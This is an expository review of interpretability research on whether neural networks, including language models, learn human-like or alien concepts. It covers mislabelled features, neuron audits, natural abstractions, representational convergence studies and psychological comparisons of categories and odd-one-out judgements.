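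One interpretation is that these directions work like variables in a computer program, with contents that are set anew for each text. A fixed label would fail because the contents change, but the role would be easy to describe as "which of this text's main ideas is active now". Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the pairs instead represent some general property that people find hard to interpret. Researchers could test this by writing texts that introduce the same two ideas in a different order or setting, and checking whether the latents swap sides as they should if the first interpretation is right.

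### Labels that fit only some of the activations

A convincing label can also be wrong. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that was automatically labelled "references to coffee" but is also active on "coffin". The researchers suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The ordinary model wrote about a coffin, while the altered one used words like "casket". The feature apparently tracks the letters "coff", which would explain why suppressing it led the model to use other words for a coffin. The error was therefore in the label, not in the feature or the intervention.

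Two more features in the same model had similar problems. One, labelled as being about Morocco, also responds to "mor" inside other words. Another, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, is also active on the exposure of a photograph. These are a few chosen examples, so they don't show how common the problem is. A different coffee feature, in an earlier layer, worked well in English, German and Japanese. But random test passages rarely mention coffins, so a labeller could give the "coff" feature a high score without finding the mistake.

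Labels also tend to describe a unit's strongest activations better than its weak ones. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, describes a neuron that responds to the *Titanic*. The neuron also responds more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period, so the label "the *Titanic*" fits its top passages well but is a poor guide to the rest.

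How much this matters depends on how much the weak activations affect the model's output. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in a Qwen model to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. A label for the strong activations may therefore describe most of what a neuron contributes, even if it predicts the neuron's activity badly most of the time.

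The *Titanic* neuron also seemed to have some unrelated functions. It was often active where the next word was "boat", and the labelling tool had missed this because it looked only at earlier text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives another example, from Llama 3.1 8B. One neuron is active in a prompt whose answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in another whose answer is John, the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's activating passages doesn't mention the name.

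This works because a neuron can respond to many kinds of input but has only one output direction. Its activation affects later layers only by setting how far it pushes along that direction or the opposite one. Two unrelated kinds of input can therefore produce a single, easily described output. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

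### From 1.7% of neurons to 90%

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, argues that mistakes of this kind misled the whole field. He helped to pioneer the study of individual neurons at OpenAI and had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail. He and his colleagues have done preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, in which they count a neuron that can be positive or negative as having two "poles", one for each sign. They estimate that about 90% of poles have one main function, though many of these also have a few minor, related ones. About 7% have two related functions, and the team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

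Cammarata compares this with two results from 2023. In Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability rubric, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these were 5,203 of GPT-2's 307,000 neurons, and that GPT-4's short explanations captured more than half of the variance for each.

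| | Network | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | A small one-layer language model | Rater's score out of 14 | Median of 0 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 | Explanation captures over half of the variance | About 1.7% of neurons |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Pole has one main job | About 90% of poles |

The increase is too large to ignore, but these figures measure different things. Qwen3-32B is a much larger and newer model than the other two, and the language models that write explanations have improved greatly since GPT-4. The thresholds also differ. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one word in a thousand and is otherwise spread evenly between −1 and 1. A label that predicts every strong activation perfectly, and nothing else, would capture only about 23% of the variance in ordinary text, because the weak activations are much more common. The neuron would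 fail a 50% threshold, but an auditor could still reasonably say that it responds mainly to one thing.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what an auditor counts as "one thing". Researchers would need to run the old tests on Qwen and the new audit on GPT-2 to separate the effects of the model from those of the tool.

Cammarata comes close to such a comparison for images. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, the photograph classifier with the high-low frequency detectors. He changed parts of the architecture, but not the network's size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He blames the original design for overloading the later layers. In this case, part of the problem was in the network, but it came from an ordinary design flaw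 rather than alien concepts.

Poor labels explain other cases. Researchers long treated an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and cars as a classic example of polysemanticity, but Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. Other neurons seem to acquire related meanings during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

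Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested descriptions of neurons in a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the "coff" feature illustrates. More impressively, the descriptions made it possible to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The team also grouped each neuron's activations by their causes and effects, and found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some remain polysemantic.

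Other researchers are more sceptical, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. That figure may be compatible with 90%, because someone can know what most neurons mainly do without knowing how they work together. Cammarata himself accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

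This limitation is serious because so many neurons are involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its prediction error from rising more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, even though the share of neurons falls. So even if every neuron had a good label, the explanation for each token would still be very long. The post doesn't test the labels, but inneratom-ai plans to check the 90% figure in a separate study.

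That check depends on which text is used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying gibberish, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and random patterns that the model has to learn on the spot. A label that works on ordinary documents could fail on these, much as the label "coffee" fails on "coffin".

Even if the 90% figure holds up, having one main job doesn't mean representing a human concept. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly argues that a network could really be built from basic units even if few of them match anything people find interpretable. An auditor who lacks the exact concept may also settle for the nearest familiar word, so some unfamiliar concepts could be hidden among the neurons that seem to be understood. The 2–4% of poles that nobody understands yet are a more obvious place to look.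 In a network with a million neurons, and so two million poles, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles, and any of the explanations for a failed label could apply to each.

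## Why might networks arrive at human concepts, and why might they not?

The reason networks learn the concepts they do affects how likely it is that the neurons nobody understands represent unfamiliar ones. Some researchers think the world itself favours certain concepts, so almost any good learner will learn them. Others think concepts depend on a learner's senses, memory and goals, and that a network could perform very well using concepts people have never needed. The question also matters for AI systems' goals. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that an AI system can only have goals about things in its own model of the world, so a system meant to make paperclips needs something in that model that corresponds to paperclips.

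### Information that stays relevant far away

A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and a complete description would list the position and velocity of each one. You need very little of this information to predict how the air will affect something on the other side of the room. The molecules collide so often that the details quickly scramble, and only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, remain useful at a distance.

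The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks that most of the world is like this. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), he proposes that a small summary of a system usually contains all the information about it that is relevant far away, that ordinary human concepts such as "tree" are summaries of this kind, and that many different learners will find roughly the same ones. One of these claims could be true without the others. A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes an early simulation with a randomly wired network of variables. Two distant regions, each with 110 variables, shared only about 3 to 10 dimensions of information, so the summary was small. But people have no concepts for the parts of a random network, so the simulation couldn't test whether such summaries match human concepts.

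Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one learner's concepts must translate into another's. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden quantities. Alice's quantity Λ is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ)

Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

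Mediation means once you know Λ, you learn nothing more about one part by studying the other. Redundancy means you can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. A thermometer in either half gives the same reading, and once you have it, knowing about the molecules in one half doesn't help you predict those in the other.

If Λ meets both conditions and Bob's own hidden quantity meets the mediation condition, Bob can calculate Λ from his quantity. This is because his quantity must account for everything the two halves have in common, including the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice has no guarantee that Bob can calculate her quantity unless it is a natural latent.

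The result still holds approximately when its conditions are only approximately met. Suppose a coin of unknown bias is flipped in two batches of 1,000. Either batch usually shows whether heads or tails is in the majority, but if the coin is nearly fair, the two batches can have different majorities. Guessing one batch's majority from the other leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem then implies that someone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

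The guarantee only applies in one direction, though. Bob's hidden quantity could be a complete record of every molecule in one half of the gas, which would meet the mediation condition. He could calculate the temperature from it, but he might never do so, and Alice couldn't recover the record from the temperature. Similarly, a network could contain everything it needs to compute a human concept without having a feature for it. It could also contain a lot of information for which people have no concept. Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited capacity to settle on the smallest quantity that meets the mediation condition, which is the natural latent when one exists. That is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not as part of the proof.

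Wentworth accepts that some minds may not use every natural abstraction. People on a tropical island, for example, may have no concept of snow. But he claims that natural abstractions are distinct from one another, with no continuum of slightly different concepts of snow, which would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. This seems more convincing for trees than for justice, which, as one commenter notes, probably depends on human social instincts and their evolutionary history. Another commenter suggests a weaker hypothesis, in which the world allows several useful sets of concepts and ours is one of them. Researchers could then hope to find human concepts in a network, but should also expect others.

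### Do pictures and text lead to the same place?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different data and training objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". This claim is easier to check on existing networks. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, a photograph and its caption are like two shadows of the same object, and a network that learned enough from either kind would recover the object.

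They give three reasons to expect this. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer workable solutions than one that does a single task. Larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to favour simple solutions, which rules out many needlessly complicated ones.

For an idealised world, they can say exactly what the networks would converge on. Some networks learn from which things occur together, and at their best they make the similarity between a and b equal, up to a constant, to

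log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) P(b) is what that probability would be by chance. If sledges appear near snow eight times as often as chance, their similarity is log 8. In the idealised world, each event has exactly one image and one description, so sledges and snow go together equally often in both, and an image network and a text network learn the same similarities. Real images and sentences don't pair up like this. Huh and colleagues themselves mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write but hard to photograph.

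To test real networks, Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia and gave the images to a vision model and the captions to a language model. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model and counted how many were on both lists. An item with two shared neighbours scores 0.2, and the overall score is the average across all items. Better language models generally scored higher. The highest score was about 0.16, which means the two models shared fewer than two of the ten neighbours on average, but this is still far above the 0.01 or so expected by chance with 1,024 items. Huh and colleagues leave open whether that counts as strong agreement. They also compared 78 vision models with one another and found that models that could do more tasks agreed more.

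Part of the apparent convergence came from how similarity was measured. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Wide networks represent each input with so many numbers that two unrelated sets of activations will look somewhat alike. Deep networks have more layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each have 900 possible pairs of layers, so the best pair will score high partly by chance.

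Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the images, then repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. They took the score τ that only about 5% of the shuffled runs exceeded, and rescaled the real score s to

max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

A raw score of 0.40 with τ = 0.25 becomes 0.20. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for linear CKA, a score that compares the overall arrangement of the inputs, but stayed near 0.85 for the nearest-neighbour score. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks increasingly match in which inputs are neighbours but not in the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that these scores differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so it isn't obvious how to interpret the contrast.

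*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found a problem with the nearest-neighbour score too. In a collection of only 1,024 items, a picture of a car may have few other vehicles near it, so both models pick the same ones. In a larger collection, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the collection grew to 15 million items, the score for one such pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections, so the size of the collection can't fully explain the low score.

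Agreement held steady when Gröger and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so the agreement they call local reflects broad categories. The image and text models both group cars together, but they arrange the cars within that group differently.

Captions might leave out the pose, so Koepke and colleagues tested much longer ones. Agreement rose at first, then levelled off at around 100 to 250 words. On a strict measure of the overall arrangement, it reached only 51–58% of the agreement between two vision models. Language models from different families arrange the fine detail in nearly the same way, so it isn't noise.

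The evidence that stronger language models agree more with vision models is also weaker now. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that recent models that score higher on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks no longer agree more with vision models. The trend partly continues on benchmarks that Huh and colleagues used, such as HellaSwag. Results for video and audio are mixed. Gröger and colleagues found a clear trend between language models and large video models, whereas Koepke and colleagues found a slight one for video and none for audio.

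*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation, arguing that a probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge on it. That is partly a complaint about wording, since Huh and colleagues do write about a representation of that distribution. A bigger problem for their hypothesis is that the evidence supports shared broad categories, at least for images and text, but gives little support to a single shared model of reality.

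### Agreement between networks is not agreement with people

Even if all networks converged, they could converge on concepts that people don't have. For example, one network can learn the faint patterns behind adversarial examples from another network, though people barely notice them. Two networks that both rely on such patterns would agree with each other but not with people.

Networks also have a lot in common besides the world they describe. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. Trained models had a similarity score of 0.612, lower than the 0.864 for untrained models with random weights. The untrained models had learned nothing about reality, so their similarity must come from a shared design and shared inputs. A high score alone is therefore poor evidence of common concepts. Trained models may still share concepts,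 since their similarity could come from what they learned.

Huh and colleagues raise a related worry about their own hypothesis. Developers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they prefer designs that suit the available chips. If other designs would work just as well with different concepts, a survey of today's networks wouldn't show it. Their best direct evidence linking networks to people concerns colour. Language models and data on which colours occur together in images both produce arrangements of colours that resemble the way people perceive them. But colour may be an unusually favourable case, and tests of whether networks judge similarity as people do give a better idea of how closely the two match overall.

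### Different senses, memory and goals

Koepke and colleagues borrow the term *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the part of the world that an animal perceives. A tick senses differences in heat, and a bat senses echoes. An image classifier is limited too, because it typically learns from still photographs, while people see things move and can walk around them. This may help explain why some models recognise elephants by their hide rather than their shape.

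A learner's concepts depend partly on its memory, because concepts help it cope with too much information. Wentworth gives the example of the DNA that similar trees share. It helps predict many trees in many places, so it could count as a natural abstraction, but it is far too long for anyone to hold in mind. People can refer to it and study it without knowing the sequence, while a large network might store such a summary and use it directly. When a learner doesn't have room for the whole summary, its goals help determine what it keeps, so learners with different goals can also end up with different concepts in the same world.

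People's concepts change with their goals too. A commenter on Wentworth's post gives two examples. American law once held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, up to an indefinite height. Aeroplanes made that inconvenient, so the law changed what owning land meant. The second example is that traditional Polynesian navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some anthropologists, despite having similar brains to the navigators, misunderstood this badly and took the island for an emergency refuge, even though it may not exist. Anthropologists did eventually work out the method, so this is better evidence that unfamiliar concepts can be taught than that some are beyond people.

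### Olah's curve

Even if some networks learn human concepts, more capable ones may not keep them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019) describes a conjecture by Chris Olah, a pioneer of research on the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, who wrote the post, stresses that it gives his own interpretation of Olah's views. According to the conjecture, very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat stronger models are harder to understand because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use confused versions instead. As models approach human ability, their concepts become clearer and more familiar. Beyond human ability, models use increasingly alien abstractions and become harder to interpret again.

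The first dip may not occur in all networks. *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* reports an exchange with Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition. Nanda wasn't convinced that the dip exists for language models, because one-layer transformers are easier to interpret than large ones, which isn't the case for image networks. The other person replied that one-layer models might just be at the start of the curve, where networks are easy to interpret. Cammarata's audit of a recent language model would fit the later rise, but can't confirm it without a comparable audit of older models.

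The curve also places concepts along a single line, with human ones somewhere in the middle. Concepts can differ in many ways at once, so a network could go from worse to better than people without ever using their concepts. In that case the curve might have no peak, or have one only in fields where people had already found the most useful concepts.

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue more directly for the final fall. They reject the view that larger models will automatically close the gap with people. They expect adversarial examples to persist, and they think superhuman systems such as AlphaGo and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, suggest that the gap will widen. Where a system is superhuman, people by definition don't yet know how to do what it does.

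Superhuman ability alone doesn't show that a system has concepts people lack. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic, but it uses familiar concepts faster and more accurately than people can. A chess program could win by examining more positions. To support the argument, researchers need to find a concept inside a superhuman system that experts didn't already have and that explains some of the system's advantage. Schut and colleagues tried to do this with AlphaZero.

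### Could a concept be impossible to translate?

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that the idea of a wholly untranslatable set of concepts makes no sense. An interpreter has reason to think that a creature's noises express beliefs only after connecting some of the noises with things in the world and assuming that many of the beliefs are true. Doing this is already the start of translation, so an interpreter who can't do it at all has no evidence that there is anything to translate.

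Koepke and colleagues quote an opposing remark by Ludwig Wittgenstein, that if a lion could talk, we wouldn't be able to understand it. They take the reason to be that the lion's world is so different from ours. Davidson would presumably have asked what reason we had to think the lion was talking if we couldn't understand it.

Davidson's argument is about sentences, but it carries over fairly well to features. Researchers take unlabelled features seriously partly because they recognise others in the same network, such as "Byzantine Empire". Partial failures of translation are still possible, and Davidson's point about these was that nobody can draw a sharp line between a different concept and a different belief. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion calls it a yawl, another kind of two-masted boat. Your companion may have misjudged the position of the rear mast, or may use the word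 "yawl" differently. The models that identify fish by the anglers' fingers raise the same problem. You could say that such a model has false beliefs about fish, or that it has a concept that covers both fish and the hands that hold them. Either way, there is a local gap to investigate, and Davidson's argument doesn't limit how many such gaps a network can have or how hard they are to close.

Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) shows why good performance so far can't settle which concept a learner has. An object is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. But a learner who concludes that all emeralds are grue will expect those first examined in 2030 or later to be blue.

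"Grue" sounds contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that for someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", the definition of "green" would mention a date, since it means grue before 2030 and bleen afterwards. He thought that people prefer "green" because they have a long record of using it for predictions. A network has no such record of its own, although its design and training data may favour some concepts over others. The example also limits what Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can do, because the theorem applies to learners who make the same predictions. People who predict with "green" and people who predict with "grue" disagree about the future, even though they agree about the past.

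Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, philosophers of language, ask what makes an AI system's internal states about anything. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), they discuss a program that scores loan applicants. On their view, what a score means depends partly on the program's history and surroundings, so looking at the program's neurons isn't enough to tell what the score means. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics* (2024), they consider systems whose states have content that people don't share, and systems whose states get their content differently from the way human words do.

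*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar problem for similarity scores. A feature that is active for horses, and also for cows on dark nights, might mean "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or mean "horse or cow in the dark" and always be right. Two networks could both have this feature and score highly for agreement, but the score wouldn't show which meaning is correct. The paper suggests looking at what the network uses the feature for, as with the neuron for whales, bats and mice.

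### Where the two sides expect different results

Few people hold either view in its pure form. Huh and colleagues allow that special-purpose systems may find their own shortcuts, and Wentworth allows that learners can lack some concepts. But the two views still lead to different expectations, including about brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if brains also represent the shared model of reality, whatever moves networks towards that model should make them more like brains.

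| Test | If learners converge | If they diverge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give text models fuller descriptions of images | Fine-grained agreement with vision models keeps rising | Agreement levels off |
| Study stronger and stronger models in one field | People can name or learn a growing share of their features | The share falls once models outperform people |
| Remove the unnamed features from a superhuman model | It loses little of its advantage | It loses much of its advantage |
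| Make networks more like one another | They also become more like brains | They may not |
| Train a network without human data | Human concepts reappear | It finds concepts suited to its own task and limits |

Results on the first test favour divergence so far, because longer captions stopped increasing agreement between image and text models well before the models agreed on the details. The last test is especially informative because a network that learns from human text or photographs may pick up human concepts by imitation. AlphaZero nearly meets that test's conditions, since it learned chess by playing against itself, although people invented the game.

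## Does training on human text force a language model to adopt human concepts?

Language models are nearly the opposite of AlphaZero, because people wrote most of the text they learn from. In pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token. Its penalty each time is −log P, where P is the probability it gave to the token that came next. If writers treat two things differently, a model that doesn't distinguish between them incurs a higher penalty.

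Suppose "flew" follows "the robin" 20% of the time and "the penguin" 2% of the time, and both phrases are equally common. A model that doesn't distinguish the two birds can do no better than predict 11% after either. Its loss on these predictions is about 0.07 bits higher, on average, than that of a model that tells them apart. The difference is tiny, but similar differences recur across trillions of tokens, so training pushes a model to learn any distinction that regularly affects what people write next.

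Some direct evidence supports the idea that training on human text leads a language model to adopt human concepts. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) derives representations of concepts from language models and finds that they predict many human judgements of similarity. On one test, they stayed below the ceiling of about 68%, which reflects how often people agree with one another.

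However, the argument covers only what a model has to keep track of, not how it does so. Networks can add numbers using different algorithms, such as the "clock" and the "pizza", and give the same answers. Networks that write about birds could also produce the same text in different ways.

A model could also represent human concepts without relying on them. A historian of astrology could write a convincing horoscope but wouldn't rely on astrology to make decisions. A language model has to predict what both believers and sceptics write, so it needs some grasp of both sets of concepts, and it may also use concepts of its own. The character-counting features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are a mild example of such concepts. These features help the model predict text, but few writers have ever thought about whether they are between 35 and 55 characters into a line.

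### Birds, and how typical a robin is

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people rate some members of a category as more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) digitised three classic sets of such ratings, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories, and compared them with more than 40 language models.

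The researchers used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's word vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match with adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance-level overlap and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the network and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with only 340 million parameters, had one of the best scores, 0.60. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older still and give each word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern models. Broad categories such as "bird" and "furniture" therefore seem easy to learn from how people use words, whatever the model's design.

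The match with human judgments of typicality, however, was weak. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to its category's vector, for example "robin" to "bird", and compared the ranking with people's ratings. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most text-generating models. But this tests only one place where a model might store the information. A model whose vectors for "robin" and "penguin" are equally close to "bird" could still compute which is more typical when asked.

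The title of the paper refers to a trade-off between compression and meaning. Shani and colleagues score any way of sorting N items into groups as

L = I(X; C) + β × (average squared distance from each item to the centre of its group)

where

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n

and n is the size of each group. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. With eight items in two groups of four, it is 3 − 2 = 1 bit, because knowing the group halves the number of candidates. It falls to 0 if all eight are in one group and rises to 3 if each has its own. Large groups keep this term low but tend to throw unlike things together, which raises the second term. A lower total means a more efficient grouping.

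With β = 1, the groups derived from the models always scored lower than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep less efficient categories that are more useful for flexible reasoning. This conclusion goes beyond what they measured, because k-means looks for groups with a small spread, which lowers the second term of the score, while human categories did not develop to be compact in a model's vector space. The k-means groups would probably have scored lower even if the model organised its knowledge much as people do. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between these scores and performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

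### Smells, tastes and movements

Language models should learn less from text about things that people notice but rarely write down. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested this with about 4,442 words that people had rated on 18 scales. Seven scales measured properties not tied to a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through each sense, including sensations inside the body. Five measured how much they experience it through actions of the foot, hand, mouth, torso or head.

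Four models rated the same words under nearly the same instructions. Xu and colleagues tested whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of scales on which they found no evidence of lower agreement.

| Model | Trained on images too | Other scales (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movements (of 5) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
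| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models didn't match people on any sensory or motor scale. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on the scales most closely related to vision. How closely a scale related to vision explained about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, compared with 26% from PaLM to Gemini. Training on images probably helped, but GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, and Gemini's results show that training on images isn't enough to make a model match people.

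The instructions for at least one scale asked how "human beings" would rate each word, so the models did badly even when they only had to describe what people experience.

A learner can still know a lot about a sense it lacks. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision represent colours much as sighted people do. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT models to judge how similar pairs of sensory stimuli are. The answers reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral on which people arrange musical pitches. So text conveys a good deal about how colours relate to one another, even if it conveys less about how much smell contributes to a person's idea of a flower. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see this kind of work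 as a way to separate what language and the senses each contribute to human concepts.

The four models are now old, but newer ones still differ from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeats two psychology experiments on 21 models, in which participants list properties of abstract concepts. It finds a large and consistent difference in how people and models ground those concepts in experience. It also uses sparse autoencoders on two Gemma 3 models and finds signs of features related to the senses, internal states and social life. A model can apparently represent these aspects of a concept without mentioning them as people do.

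### The odd one out

Ratings only cover the scales that a researcher thought to include. Researchers can instead show people three objects, ask which is the odd one out, and work out from their choices what they paid attention to. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato, milk and a table, where the table is the odd one out because the others are food. If wine replaces the table, the tomato may become the odd one out.

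To find the dimensions behind such choices, researchers give each object a list of weights, none of them negative, and adjust the weights until they predict the choices well. The predicted probability that people pair objects i and j, leaving out k, is

exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) / [exp(xᵢ·xⱼ) + exp(xᵢ·xₖ) + exp(xⱼ·xₖ)]

where xᵢ is the list of weights for object i. Suppose there are two dimensions, food and drink, and that the tomato is (1, 0), milk and wine are both (1, 1), and the table is (0, 0). With the table present, the model pairs the tomato with milk 58% of the time. With wine present, it pairs milk with wine 58% of the time. Nobody tells the procedure what the dimensions mean. Researchers name them afterwards by looking at the objects with the largest weights.

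Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, applied this to 1,854 everyday objects. They collected about 4.7 million choices each from GPT-3.5, which read descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision, which saw photographs, and used a similar number of existing human choices. For each model and for people, 66 dimensions were enough to predict most of what was predictable. These dimensions correctly predicted 57% of new choices by GPT-3.5, 63% by Gemini and 64% by the same people, compared with 33% for guessing.

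Many dimensions, such as animals, food and transport, appeared in all three sets. Some appeared only in the human set, including white, red, black and tubular, which fits the weakness on sensory scales. Others appeared only in the models, including vegetables, headwear and livestock. Du and colleagues point out that people may include vegetables under food.

None of those model-only dimensions is alien, but this test was unlikely to reveal alien concepts, because people have names for all the objects and find the question easy.

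Du and colleagues also compared the object similarities implied by open models' choices with the similarities between the models' activations for those objects. The two correlated at 0.55 for Llama 3.1 but only 0.38 for Qwen2-VL, a model trained on images and text. Llama 3.1's choices and activations correlated with people's choices almost equally, at 0.51 and 0.49, while Qwen2-VL's choices correlated at 0.70 and its activations at only 0.42. Perhaps Qwen2-VL has a good picture of how people judge objects and uses it to answer, or perhaps comparing whole activations, the simplest measure of its internal geometry, is too crude to find the concepts it uses.

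### The same choice for different reasons

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, examined what underlies this kind of agreement in VGG-16, an image classifier trained on photographs with category labels rather than on text. They calculated its odd-one-out choices from its activations for 24,102 photographs and derived 70 dimensions, compared with 68 for people. The network's similarities between objects correlated with people's at 0.55.

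The human dimensions behind this score mostly concerned what an object is or what it is for, while the network's more often concerned how it looks. Even dimensions that seemed to match had different boundaries. For example, the network's "animal" dimension was strong for some cages and mesh, and weak for some photographs of animals. In a sizeable share of cases, the network and people picked the same odd one out using different dimensions.

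Human language may reduce this difference without removing it. CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions, also relied more on appearance than people did, but less than the other image networks. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* trained several image models directly on human similarity judgements, which raised their agreement with people on the odd-one-out task by between 21% and 74% in relative terms. The models could learn these distinctions, but their original training hadn't led them to give the distinctions the same importance as people do.

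Even a perfect similarity score would not show that a network uses the same features as people. Suppose people compare fruit by size and sweetness, each on a scale from 0 to 10. A network might instead use (size + sweetness)/√2 and (size − sweetness)/√2. This change of axes keeps every distance between fruits the same, so the similarity score would be perfect. But one of the network's features would mean something like "bigger than it is sweet", which nobody has a word for. Requiring weights to be non-negative, as the odd-one-out method does, rules out many such changes. However, researchers chose that requirement because it gives dimensions that people can interpret, and the network's own features need not meet it.

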